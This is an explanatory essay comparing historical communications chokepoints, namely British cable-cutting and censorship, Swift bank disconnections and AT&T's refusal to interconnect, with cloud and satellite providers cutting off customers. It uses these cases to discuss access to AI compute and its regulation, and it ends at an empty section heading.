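On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the crew of a cable ship, the Alert, severed almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. A coded telegram reached Dover just after midnight, the ship had set sail by 01:52, and at 03:15 its crew lowered a hook to dredge the seabed. They finished a few hours later. Britain needed a ship, a plan and command of the sea to do this, but not the cooperation of the cables' operators.

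After the cuts, Germany could still communicate through a powerful radio station near Berlin and send telegrams over the cables of neutral countries. But it lost its own direct lines across the Atlantic, and Britain could monitor the remaining routes more easily.

The equivalent of the Alert for Swift is a regulation. On 15 March 2012 the EU's member governments barred companies such as Swift from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions aimed at stopping Iran's nuclear programme. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would comply. Two days later it cut off about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU gave Swift more time to comply. Swift (2022) lists the orders and the disconnections that followed.

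| Banks disconnected | EU measure | Date of measure | Date of disconnection | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 30 Iranian banks | Council decision, then Regulation 267/2012 | 15 March 2012 | 17 March 2012 | 2 |
| 7 Russian banks and their Russian subsidiaries | Regulation 2022/345 | 1 March 2022 | 12 March 2022 | 11 |
| 3 Belarusian banks and their subsidiaries | Regulation 2022/398 | 9 March 2022 | 20 March 2022 | 11 |
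| Further Russian and Belarusian banks | Regulations 2022/879 and 2022/877 | 3 June 2022 | 14 June 2022 | 11 |

Most of the eleven days was a notice period. Swift's *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022) describes the process. Swift told the affected banks, sent other customers the exact codes and disconnection time, and then removed the seven banks between 10:00 and 23:00 GMT on a single Saturday. It cancelled any messages still in the queue, which could not be retrieved, and ended the banks' contracts. Disconnected banks could not request copies of their old messages.

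The effect of these exclusions is much harder to establish than their speed. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, and Swift reconnected many Iranian banks in January 2016, after the EU removed them from its sanctions list. But the EU had also frozen the banks' assets and stopped buying Iranian oil, so nobody can say how much losing access to Swift contributed to the agreement.

In Russia's case, the EU limited the damage from the start. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Bars 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT, but Spares Those in Energy* reports that the first list left out the banks that handled energy payments, presumably because European countries were still buying Russian oil and gas. Under a messaging ban, two banks can still arrange a payment through another channel. In July 2025, more than three years after the first disconnections, the EU widened the ban to cover all transactions with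 the listed banks, so European governments evidently did not think that blocking messages was enough.

### Reading the traffic

On 4 August 1914, before the Alert sailed, a government censor took up his post at Porthcurno in Cornwall, where Atlantic cables came ashore. Other censors took up posts across the empire, including one in the Eastern Telegraph Company's office in Hong Kong. The BBC reports that 50,000 messages a day passed through British offices, which had 180 censors, or nearly 280 messages per censor. Another 400 censors worked at 120 stations overseas, and together they handled 80 million messages during the war.

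The most famous interception came in January 1917. Germany was about to start sinking neutral ships without warning and expected that this might bring the United States into the war. Its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. President Woodrow Wilson, who hoped to broker a peace, had allowed the German ambassador in Washington to use the State Department's cable. According to *The Zimmermann Telegram* (Bellamy, 2016), German officials handed the coded text to the American embassy in Berlin, which sent it through Copenhagen to a relay station in the far west of England and on to Washington. British naval codebreakers, known as Room 40, copied it at the relay station.

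Germany had a neutral government's permission to use that government's line, and Britain read the message anyway because the line crossed British soil.

Britain then had to use the message without revealing how it was obtained. Publishing the intercepted text would have shown the Germans that their code was broken and the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic traffic. Admiral William Hall, the head of naval intelligence, knew that the German embassy in Washington would have forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph. On 10 February a British agent bribed a telegraph employee in Mexico City for that copy, which had a different date and heading, so the leak appeared to come from Mexico. A German inquiry in April concluded that the codes were safe and blamed a traitor. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal with the same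 title as Bellamy's, includes a translation of the inquiry's report.

American newspapers reported the telegram on 1 March, and the United States declared war on 6 April. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by historians at the British Foreign Office, quotes the codebreaking historian David Kahn's view that no other single piece of codebreaking has had such enormous consequences. The article in the American journal argues more cautiously that losses to German submarines would very probably have brought the United States into the war eventually, and that the telegram brought it in sooner. The dates favour the more cautious view, since the United States had broken off relations with Germany on 3 February, weeks before the telegram became public.

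The United States gained a similar view of Swift's traffic after the attacks of September 2001. Swift kept copies of its messages at an operating centre in Virginia, and the US Treasury served legal demands for records there as part of a secret programme to trace terrorists' money. Although Swift's directors came from banks around the world, the Virginia centre was subject to American law, so the Treasury did not need the consent of Belgium or the EU. Farrell and Newman treat the programme as a leading example of observation power.

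Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. Swift then rearranged its network to stop copying messages sent within Europe to the United States, and the EU negotiated an agreement, in force since August 2010, under which its police agency, Europol, checks each American request. These measures limited the access without ending it. They also depended on the newspaper reports, because until then few of the banks and customers whose records the Treasury was searching had any reason to object.

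### What a neutral operator could refuse

Swift calls itself a neutral utility with no authority to make sanctions decisions, and it has sometimes held to that principle under considerable pressure. In October 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and Israel fought a war in Gaza, campaigners called on it to disconnect both countries. Swift (2014) refused, saying it would not cut off institutions "as a result of political pressure" and that such decisions belonged to governments and legislators. In 2022 it again waited, promising to disconnect Russian banks once it was legally instructed to, according to Banking Exchange's *SWIFT engages with global leaders to restrict Russian banks*.

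Swift could therefore cite its neutrality when refusing campaigners and foreign politicians, but it still had to obey the law of its own jurisdiction. In 2012 it disconnected banks two days after the EU's decision, which required what its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

Swift's suspension of certain Iranian banks in November 2018 fits the principle badly. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran that year and restored its own sanctions, while the EU had stayed in the agreement. Swift's account of its sanctions policy cites an EU regulation for every other disconnection, but for this one it refers only to "the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system". American officials had warned that Swift could itself face penalties, and many of the banks that own it need access to dollars. The most likely explanation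 is that Swift gave way to a government that had no formal power to order the disconnection. If so, a neutral operator can refuse a foreign state only as long as that state has no other way to hurt the operator or its owners.

The cable companies were even less able to refuse. Eastern Telegraph was a private business, but its stations were on British territory and the government put censors in them.

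### What the excluded built instead

France and Germany tried to lay rival cable networks around 1900. Headrick calls the effort hopeless, because cables were too expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. Radio could bypass the cables. By 1906 the German company Telefunken had begun building its giant station near Berlin, and in 1907 Guglielmo Marconi opened the first transatlantic stations, in Ireland and Nova Scotia.

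A pair of early transatlantic radio stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable, and was less reliable. Radio spread after the First World War partly because the cables were full and a transmitter took much less time to build than a cable. France, which had few cables, invested heavily in radio to bypass Britain's. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-powered stations and France had 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700, only slightly more than defeated Germany's 600.

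In 1924, Marconi demonstrated shortwave radio. A shortwave station cost a twentieth as much to build as a long-wave station of the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. Within six months of opening, the British Post Office's shortwave service had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia. Eastern and Associated announced that it would shut down, and the British government merged the country's overseas cable and radio services so that radio revenue could pay for the cables.

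Britain's dominance lasted about a quarter of a century after it first censored foreign telegrams. Rivals ended it with radio, which British companies and the British state also adopted, rather than by copying the cable network. But anyone with a receiver could listen to radio, so Britain spent an estimated $2.5 million a year to keep barely used cables in service. Radio had freed Germany from Britain's control of the cables, but in the Second World War codebreakers regularly read radio messages from Germany and Britain's other enemies, while Britain's cable messages stayed secret.

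Russia and China have built substitutes for parts of Swift. The Bank of Russia began work on its messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, the year of public calls to disconnect Russian banks, so Russia had eight years to prepare. By the end of 2023 the central bank reported more than 550 participants, about 160 of them outside Russia. SPFS can keep payments moving between Russian banks, but it covers only a small part of the outside world. In June 2024 the EU forbade European companies operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS, so a foreign bank that joins now puts its business with the much larger EU market at risk.

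China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, clears and settles payments in yuan, whereas Swift only carries messages. Many of CIPS's foreign users still reach it through Swift. In 2024 CIPS handled about 8.2 million payments worth some 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion), an average of about 21 million yuan each. *Did you know SWIFT is a cooperative*, from the American cooperative association NCBA CLUSA, gives Swift's average for 2021 as 42 million payment messages a day. One payment can require several messages, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but CIPS handled fewer payments in a year than Swift carried messages in a day. CIPS gives China a working system for trade in its own currency, but it does little for a Russian company that needs to be paid in euros.

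### From messages to accelerators

Like the cable companies and Swift, the operator of a compute pool answers to the state where it is incorporated and the states where its machines stand. Swift's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018 suggests that an operator also answers to any state whose market it cannot do without. A developer in Kenya that rents accelerators in Ireland from an American company could be exposed to the law of all three countries. Once someone orders a disconnection, it takes hours. A customer that changes operator to avoid being cut off may expose its traffic to a new observer, as Germany did when it turned to neutral cables.

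The economics of the two kinds of network are almost opposite. A message system is useful because of who else is on it. The number of pairs of members who can write to each other is

```
pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2
```

Swift's 11,000 members form about 60 million possible pairs. A rival with 550 members has 5% as many members but only about 151,000 pairs, or 0.25% as many. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most banks deal with only a few others, but it explains why SPFS struggles to attract foreign banks, each of which waits for others to join.

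Unlike a messaging network, a pool of accelerators is useful without other participants. A pool of 550 has about 5% of the computing power of a pool of 11,000 if its interconnect is as good, and its owner can use all of it immediately without persuading anyone to join. A country shut out of foreign clouds, unlike one shut out of Swift, mainly needs chips, electricity and engineers, and other governments can restrict the supply of chips through export controls. Money helps more with obtaining these than with Russia's problem of getting others to join SPFS, at least where chips are for sale.

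Each user of a compute pool also takes capacity from the others, so the operator of a busy pool constantly decides whose work goes first. Swift rarely has to make that kind of decision, because it can carry one bank's message without noticeably delaying another's. The telegraph was more like compute. During the First World War, military and war-related traffic filled every cable and radio station, and other users had to compete for the remaining capacity.

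The same difference changes how much an exclusion harms those who carry it out. When Swift disconnects a bank, every remaining member loses a correspondent, and European gas buyers had good reason to keep some Russian banks connected. When a cloud company closes an account on a full pool, it can rent the same accelerators to the next customer in the queue. Closing the account does some damage to its reputation and may lead it to lose a lawsuit, but while chips are scarce it may lose no revenue, and its other customers get their results sooner.

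## AT&T and the duty to interconnect

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the local companies it controlled, together called the Bell System, gained power over American competitors by refusing to connect those competitors' lines to their own. American regulators, courts and legislators spent most of the twentieth century trying to limit that power, and some legal scholars now want to apply the same remedies to AI compute.

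### How refusal worked

Alexander Graham Bell's original patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies opened. From 1895 the Bell company retaliated by refusing to sell the independents equipment and denying them access to its long-distance lines. When other manufacturers began to supply them, Bell refused to connect any line that used those manufacturers' equipment.

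When a large network refuses to connect with a small one, the large network loses much less than the small one does. In a hypothetical city where Bell has 99,000 subscribers and a newcomer has 1,000, each of the newcomer's customers can call 999 people without a connection to Bell and 99,999 with one. For each of Bell's customers, the connection adds only 1,000 people to the 98,999 they can already call.

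Even so, the independents grew quickly. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* (2010) reports that Bell operated 89% of the 266,000 American telephones in 1894 but only 50% of 6.1 million in 1908. The number of Bell telephones grew about thirteenfold over that period, and Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation, probably because competition forced it to cut prices.

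The independents never held much more than half of the country's telephones. By 1939 Bell had 83% of the telephones and 98% of the long-distance wire, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

It is not clear how much of this recovery came from withholding long-distance lines. Mueller argues in *The Telephone War* that Bell won because it could connect a caller to nearly everyone within 100 miles, and that very long lines mattered much less. The historian MacDougall thinks long distance mattered mainly because it gave AT&T a justification for taking control of its own semi-independent local companies. Broadband Breakfast cites another historian, Fischer, who points to lobbying and to lawsuits against competitors and their customers.

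### From a promise to a regulated monopoly

AT&T bought many of its rivals, and by 1913 the federal government was considering an antitrust suit. On 19 December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. According to the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, AT&T agreed to sell $30 million of stock in the telegraph company Western Union, to let competitors connect to its network, and to sell as many lines as it acquired whenever it bought a local system.

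The letter prevented the suit and gave independents access to long-distance lines, but it did little for competition. An independent that could use AT&T's lines had less reason to help build a rival long-distance network. Interconnection agreements also tended to divide territory between Bell and the independents, so neither side had to compete as hard for subscribers. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, concludes that the emphasis on interconnection cemented AT&T's control.

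In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge if state and federal regulators approved. History of Computer Communications attributes the law to the belief that consolidation was natural and inevitable. The Communications Act of 1934 then gave a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), authority over telephone service between states.

AT&T was by then a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone who asks, on reasonable terms. Common carriers file their prices and conditions in public documents called tariffs and may not charge some customers more than others for the same service. These rules protected AT&T's customers from arbitrary refusal but did not give them another company to choose. Some 1,600 independent telephone companies still existed in the 1960s, but each served its own territory, so they mostly did not compete with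 AT&T.

### Attached equipment

AT&T's tariffs also banned customers from attaching equipment to their telephones unless AT&T had supplied it. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from hearing the conversation. The FCC sided with AT&T, but in 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them privately without harming the public.

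The Carterfone linked a telephone to a two-way radio. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on it and allowed other companies' devices to connect as long as they did not damage the network. AT&T then required customers to rent one of its protective devices before connecting other companies' equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, which opened the market to answering machines, fax machines and modems from other companies.

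These rulings were among the most successful remedies and among the easiest to enforce. An attached device used almost none of AT&T's capacity, and engineers could check whether it harmed the network.

### MCI gets in, and gets cut off

Microwave Communications, Inc., later MCI, asked the FCC in 1963 for permission to carry business calls between Chicago and St. Louis by radio. AT&T opposed the request, and the FCC didn't approve it until 1969. MCI's towers could carry a call between the cities, but MCI needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' offices.

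The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) describes several ways AT&T obstructed interconnection with MCI. AT&T negotiated for months with little progress, then secretly decided to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions, which would have forced MCI to contest them state by state. In internal documents, AT&T wrote of "buying time" through "delaying tactics". It also insisted on making connections at the customer's premises, although its own study had found that this would degrade service and raise costs.

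In December 1973 a court ordered AT&T to provide the connections MCI wanted. An appeals court reversed the order on 15 April 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. On 23 April the FCC ordered AT&T to restore the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days.

The disconnection was brief, but the dispute lasted from September 1972 to May 1975. MCI postponed construction on 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff. It sued in March 1974 and won $1.8 billion in 1980, after the trial court tripled the jury's award as antitrust law requires. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit upheld some of the jury's findings, rejected others and ordered a new trial on damages. The second jury awarded about $38 million before tripling.

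MCI won a separate case in 1977 that let it offer ordinary long-distance calls. The antitrust suit punished AT&T too late to protect MCI when it was most vulnerable.

### Breaking up AT&T, then making its heirs share

The Justice Department brought its own antitrust suit in 1974. AT&T settled in January 1982, and under the consent decree it gave up its local telephone companies to seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its equipment factory and most of its research laboratories.

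The decree required the regional companies to give every long-distance carrier connections equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price. It also barred them from offering long-distance service, which removed a motive for refusal because they had no long-distance business of their own to favour. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to around half by the mid-1990s, while local service remained a monopoly almost everywhere.

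The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the regional telephone companies to share their networks with rivals. A rival could connect its own equipment to a regional company's network, install equipment in the company's buildings, resell the company's service, or rent individual parts of the network at prices the FCC based on long-run cost. In return, a regional company could enter long distance in a state once it had met a 14-item checklist there.

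Rivals depended on the regional companies even to process orders. In late 1999 they complained that Verizon, the company serving New York, was leaving many of their orders unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to its rivals, and imposed new reporting requirements.

By October 2003 the regional companies had permission to offer long-distance service in 47 states and the District of Columbia. The local competition meant to balance this proved weaker. One regional company, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI in early 2006.

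### The essential facilities test

The Seventh Circuit's decision on MCI is still the standard statement of when American antitrust law might require a monopolist to share. A plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

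MCI met the test for access to Bell's local networks because nobody could sensibly build a second set of wires to millions of homes and offices, and AT&T gave no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing. The court rejected MCI's claim to AT&T's long-distance circuits, which MCI wanted to use to reach cities its own towers did not serve. It saw no proof that these circuits were impractical to duplicate, since building such circuits was MCI's main business.

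The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) then made such claims much harder to win. The case arose from the unfilled orders in New York. A law firm that bought its local service from AT&T claimed that Verizon had served its own customers first to drive rivals' customers away.

The Court ruled that breaking the 1996 Act's sharing duties did not in itself violate antitrust law. It said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access.

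It also distinguished two older cases in which companies had lost. In one, the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and refused to sell tickets to that rival even at the retail price. In the other, an electric utility refused some towns a transmission service that it provided to other customers. Verizon, by contrast, had never shared its network voluntarily, and the parts its rivals wanted were not on sale to the public.

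### A developer refused capacity

Suppose an AI developer rents 50,000 linked accelerators from a cloud provider that also sells its own AI model. When the contract ends, the provider refuses to renew it, and the developer sues. It matters that the provider sells its own model, because the doctrine protects competitors. A cloud company with no AI business could turn the developer away without denying access to a rival.

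The claim would probably fail at the first step. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take about two-thirds of cloud spending, and Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, an influential appeals court said that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% was doubtful and 33% was too little. American courts do not normally add competitors' shares together unless the companies have acted together.

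The developer could propose a narrower market, such as clusters of 50,000 linked accelerators available this quarter, but it would need evidence that smaller or later clusters were not substitutes. A judge might also doubt that a shortage lasting a few months makes a supplier a monopolist.

The next obstacle would be showing that competitors cannot duplicate the infrastructure. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that cloud infrastructure costs too much for most businesses to duplicate. That is true of a start-up, but a court would also ask whether competitors could rent from someone else. A developer already building its own data centres would be in much the same position as MCI when it asked for AT&T's long-distance circuits.

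The provider could also cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that competing does not require its particular cluster. Sitaraman writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek's model matched or exceeded American ones with a fraction of the resources.

An outright refusal would satisfy the third element. Denial would be harder to prove if the provider renewed the contract but put the developer's jobs behind its own, or spread them across machines with slow connections between them. The New York law firm had complained of similar treatment. An offer at a very high price would be no easier to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2009 that a company with no duty to sell wholesale service to its rivals did not have to leave them a fair margin.

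The provider could contest the fourth element by showing that its pool was full. AT&T could connect MCI's lines without disconnecting its own customers, whereas 50,000 accelerators assigned to one developer are unavailable to everyone else. The Seventh Circuit cited an earlier case in which limited space could justify a refusal. This defence would be much weaker if the provider had idle machines or gave the requested ones to its own model team.

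Parts of the Supreme Court's reasoning would help the developer. Cloud providers already sell computing to the public, as the utility sold transmission, and this provider had willingly rented to the developer before. No American regulator has general power to make cloud providers share capacity. But a judge who ruled for the developer would have to set a price, a quantity and a place in the queue, and then supervise those terms as the hardware changed. The Court said that courts are poorly suited to this work.

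Even a good claim might be decided too late to help. MCI waited nine years between filing its suit and the appeals court's decision, which is several times the useful life of an AI chip by Kshirsagar's estimate.

### Regulating AI as a utility

Because antitrust suits are slow and hard to win, Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before the harm occurs. They divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and propose regulating parts of it under what they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities, the tradition that produced common carriage.

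Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest proposal is structural separation, which limits the lines of business a company may be in. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. Under a similar rule, a company that rents out computing for AI could not also sell models or applications. The proposal would not separate chip businesses from cloud businesses for now, because combining them may be beneficial.

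The alternative is a duty not to discriminate. A cloud provider could keep its own models, but it would have to accept all customers, treat them as it treats its own business units and publish uniform prices. Chip designers and manufacturers could have a similar duty while chips are scarce. The EU's Digital Markets Act also sets duties in advance for companies designated as gatekeepers. A company's own pledge of neutrality, such as Nvidia's promises about hardware, differs from common carriage because it gives customers no general right to equal treatment that a regulator can enforce.

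Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation when the concern is a provider favouring its own products, because a regulator can check separation by looking at what the company owns, while enforcing equal treatment means examining what it does. To enforce equal treatment in compute, an inspector would have to check scheduler weights, which are easy to read, and how the provider assigns machines and network paths, which is much harder to judge. AT&T's insistence on poor connection points shows how a company can formally comply and still hold a rival back.

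The two remedies also address different problems. A separated cloud provider could still refuse a customer for political reasons or charge it more than others, so Narechania and Sitaraman see a role for equal access rules as well. Uniform prices might hurt new developers, since they could end the private discounts that some now depend on.

Critics of such duties say they weaken investment. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that forced sharing may give both the monopolist and its rivals less reason to build. A simple hypothetical shows when this is a serious problem. A company can build a cluster for $1 billion, with an even chance that it will earn $1.6 billion or only $0.6 billion:

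```
no duty:                          0.5 × 1.6  + 0.5 × 0.6 = $1.1 billion
all capacity shared at cost:      0.5 × 1.0  + 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.8 billion
a quarter shared at cost:         0.5 × 1.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ $1.03 billion
```

Under the full sharing duty, the company would not build, because rivals would take the capacity at cost when it was valuable and leave the company with it when it was not. The company might still build if the duty covered only a quarter of the cluster. A duty to charge everyone the same price, without a cap on that price, would discourage building much less. The objection is therefore strongest against rules like those of 1996, which set prices close to cost, and weaker against separation or equal treatment.

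Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the present market also discourages investment, because investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could easily crush. They attribute the rapid growth of online services to separation and non-discrimination rules for internet lines. The fall in AT&T's share of long distance after 1984 also supports their argument, though cheaper technology such as microwave radio contributed to that fall.

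The other reply is that regulation entrenches the companies it is supposed to restrain. AT&T's history gives this some support. Its share of telephones rose from half to 83% while regulators gained authority, and it used their proceedings to delay MCI for years. A large cloud provider could afford to contest every ruling about prices and priority, while a small one might struggle just to comply. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that badly designed rules can keep new companies out, but argue that waiting gives today's leaders time to gain enough political power to block any rules.

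## When cloud and satellite providers cut customers off

Unlike AT&T, which was a common carrier, cloud companies can choose their customers, and their contracts usually let them suspend one that breaks the rules. Since 2021, providers have cut off, or reportedly cut off, a social network, a war-crimes prosecutor, an oil refiner and a military intelligence unit. A satellite company also reportedly cut off an army during an offensive. Most of these customers lost email, storage, hosting or communications rather than accelerators, but the operator of a compute pool has similar control over its customers' accounts and connections.

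### Breaking the provider's terms

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm the next day because Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline that night, and Parler sued AWS the next morning.

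AWS said it had raised the problem repeatedly for weeks, but Parler said it first heard that it was in breach only hours before the suspension. Parler also said AWS had seemed keen to do more business with it. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, which it blamed on a rush of new users.

Parler's contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave either side 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other could end the agreement. But the next clause let AWS end it "immediately upon notice" if AWS had the right to suspend the account, which it could do whenever it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke the rules, so the 30-day period did not protect it, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The judge, Barbara Rothstein,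 also found almost no evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a Parler competitor whose main service AWS did not yet host. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her as rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that Parler still had only a bare-bones web presence, through a Russian-owned service, when a judge refused to order AWS to restore its hosting on 21 January 2021. Ordinary web servers are among the easiest kinds of computing to rent, so Parler's difficulty was probably finding a company willing to host it.

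Microsoft took much longer to act against an Israeli military unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) puts the alleged scale at millions of calls a day. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025). In September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI subscriptions, making this the only one of these cases in which the customer lost AI services.

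In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had not opened the ministry's files. They used Microsoft's own business records, which included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could see how much the ministry was using, but it learned what the ministry was storing from The Guardian. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

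The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS, according to a Guardian report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the sources were right, the unit lost little of its stored data because of Microsoft's decision. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and when the review ended in June 2026, it promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts.

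### Sanctions

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both accounts could be true, because a provider can disconnect one official and keep serving the institution. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that ending Khan's service was the court's decision and not Microsoft's (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this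 evidence, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises The Register's reporting. The apology weakens Microsoft's claim that the court alone was responsible, but it does not settle how Microsoft and the court reached the decision.

The ICC was already leaving Microsoft by the time Milward gave evidence, as University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (October 2025) discussed. The move may have come just before US sanctions on the whole court. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Washington was preparing such sanctions, which could ban most transactions with the court after a transition of six to seven months. Her headline claim, that Microsoft has already ended the relationship, is unconfirmed and comes from one defence lawyer quoted by the Russian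 news agency TASS.

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Microsoft suspended its services in response, and Nayara's staff lost Outlook email and the Teams messaging service, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara hired the Indian company Rediff to handle its communications temporarily. It said Microsoft was also withholding its data despite fully paid licences, The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported.

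Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions and had no basis in Indian law or the contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July, and the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The interruption therefore lasted 12 days at most.

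Nayara also cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The loss of email was probably a smaller problem than the sanctions.

Microsoft, an American company, had cut off Nayara, an Indian refiner, because of European law, much as Swift, a Belgian company, suspended Iranian banks in 2018 after American pressure. After restoring Nayara's access, Microsoft said it was still discussing continued service with the EU. This suggests that the sanctions left some room for interpretation and that Microsoft had at first taken the most cautious view. A global provider has good reason to be cautious, since losing one refiner costs it far less than a penalty in a major market.

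### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, since Russia's invasion in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to shut off coverage near Beryslav, in Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* says that three unnamed people described the order.

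Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon but received few explanations, according to a reprint of the Reuters investigation in The Asian Age (2025). The reported motive was fear of nuclear escalation, according to Mishchenko's *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (2025).

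SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate", and Musk has repeatedly denied giving such an order, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The claim that he gave it depends on anonymous sources, although several people independently described the confusion that followed.

Accounts of Starlink in Ukraine often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reported that Musk had ordered coverage switched off near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to extend it. Refusing to extend a service can also change a battle, but the people planning the attack could in principle have found out beforehand that they had no coverage, whereas the troops near Beryslav had built their operation around a working connection.

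They probably had no contract to enforce either. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) explains that SpaceX supplied the service through private donations and under a contract with an American foreign aid agency. Ukraine and its allies later looked for alternatives. Nayara found a temporary email provider within days, but a network of more than 4,000 satellites takes much longer to replace. Ukraine's army still depended on Starlink in July 2025, almost three years after the reported shutdown.

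### A fault that reached other regions

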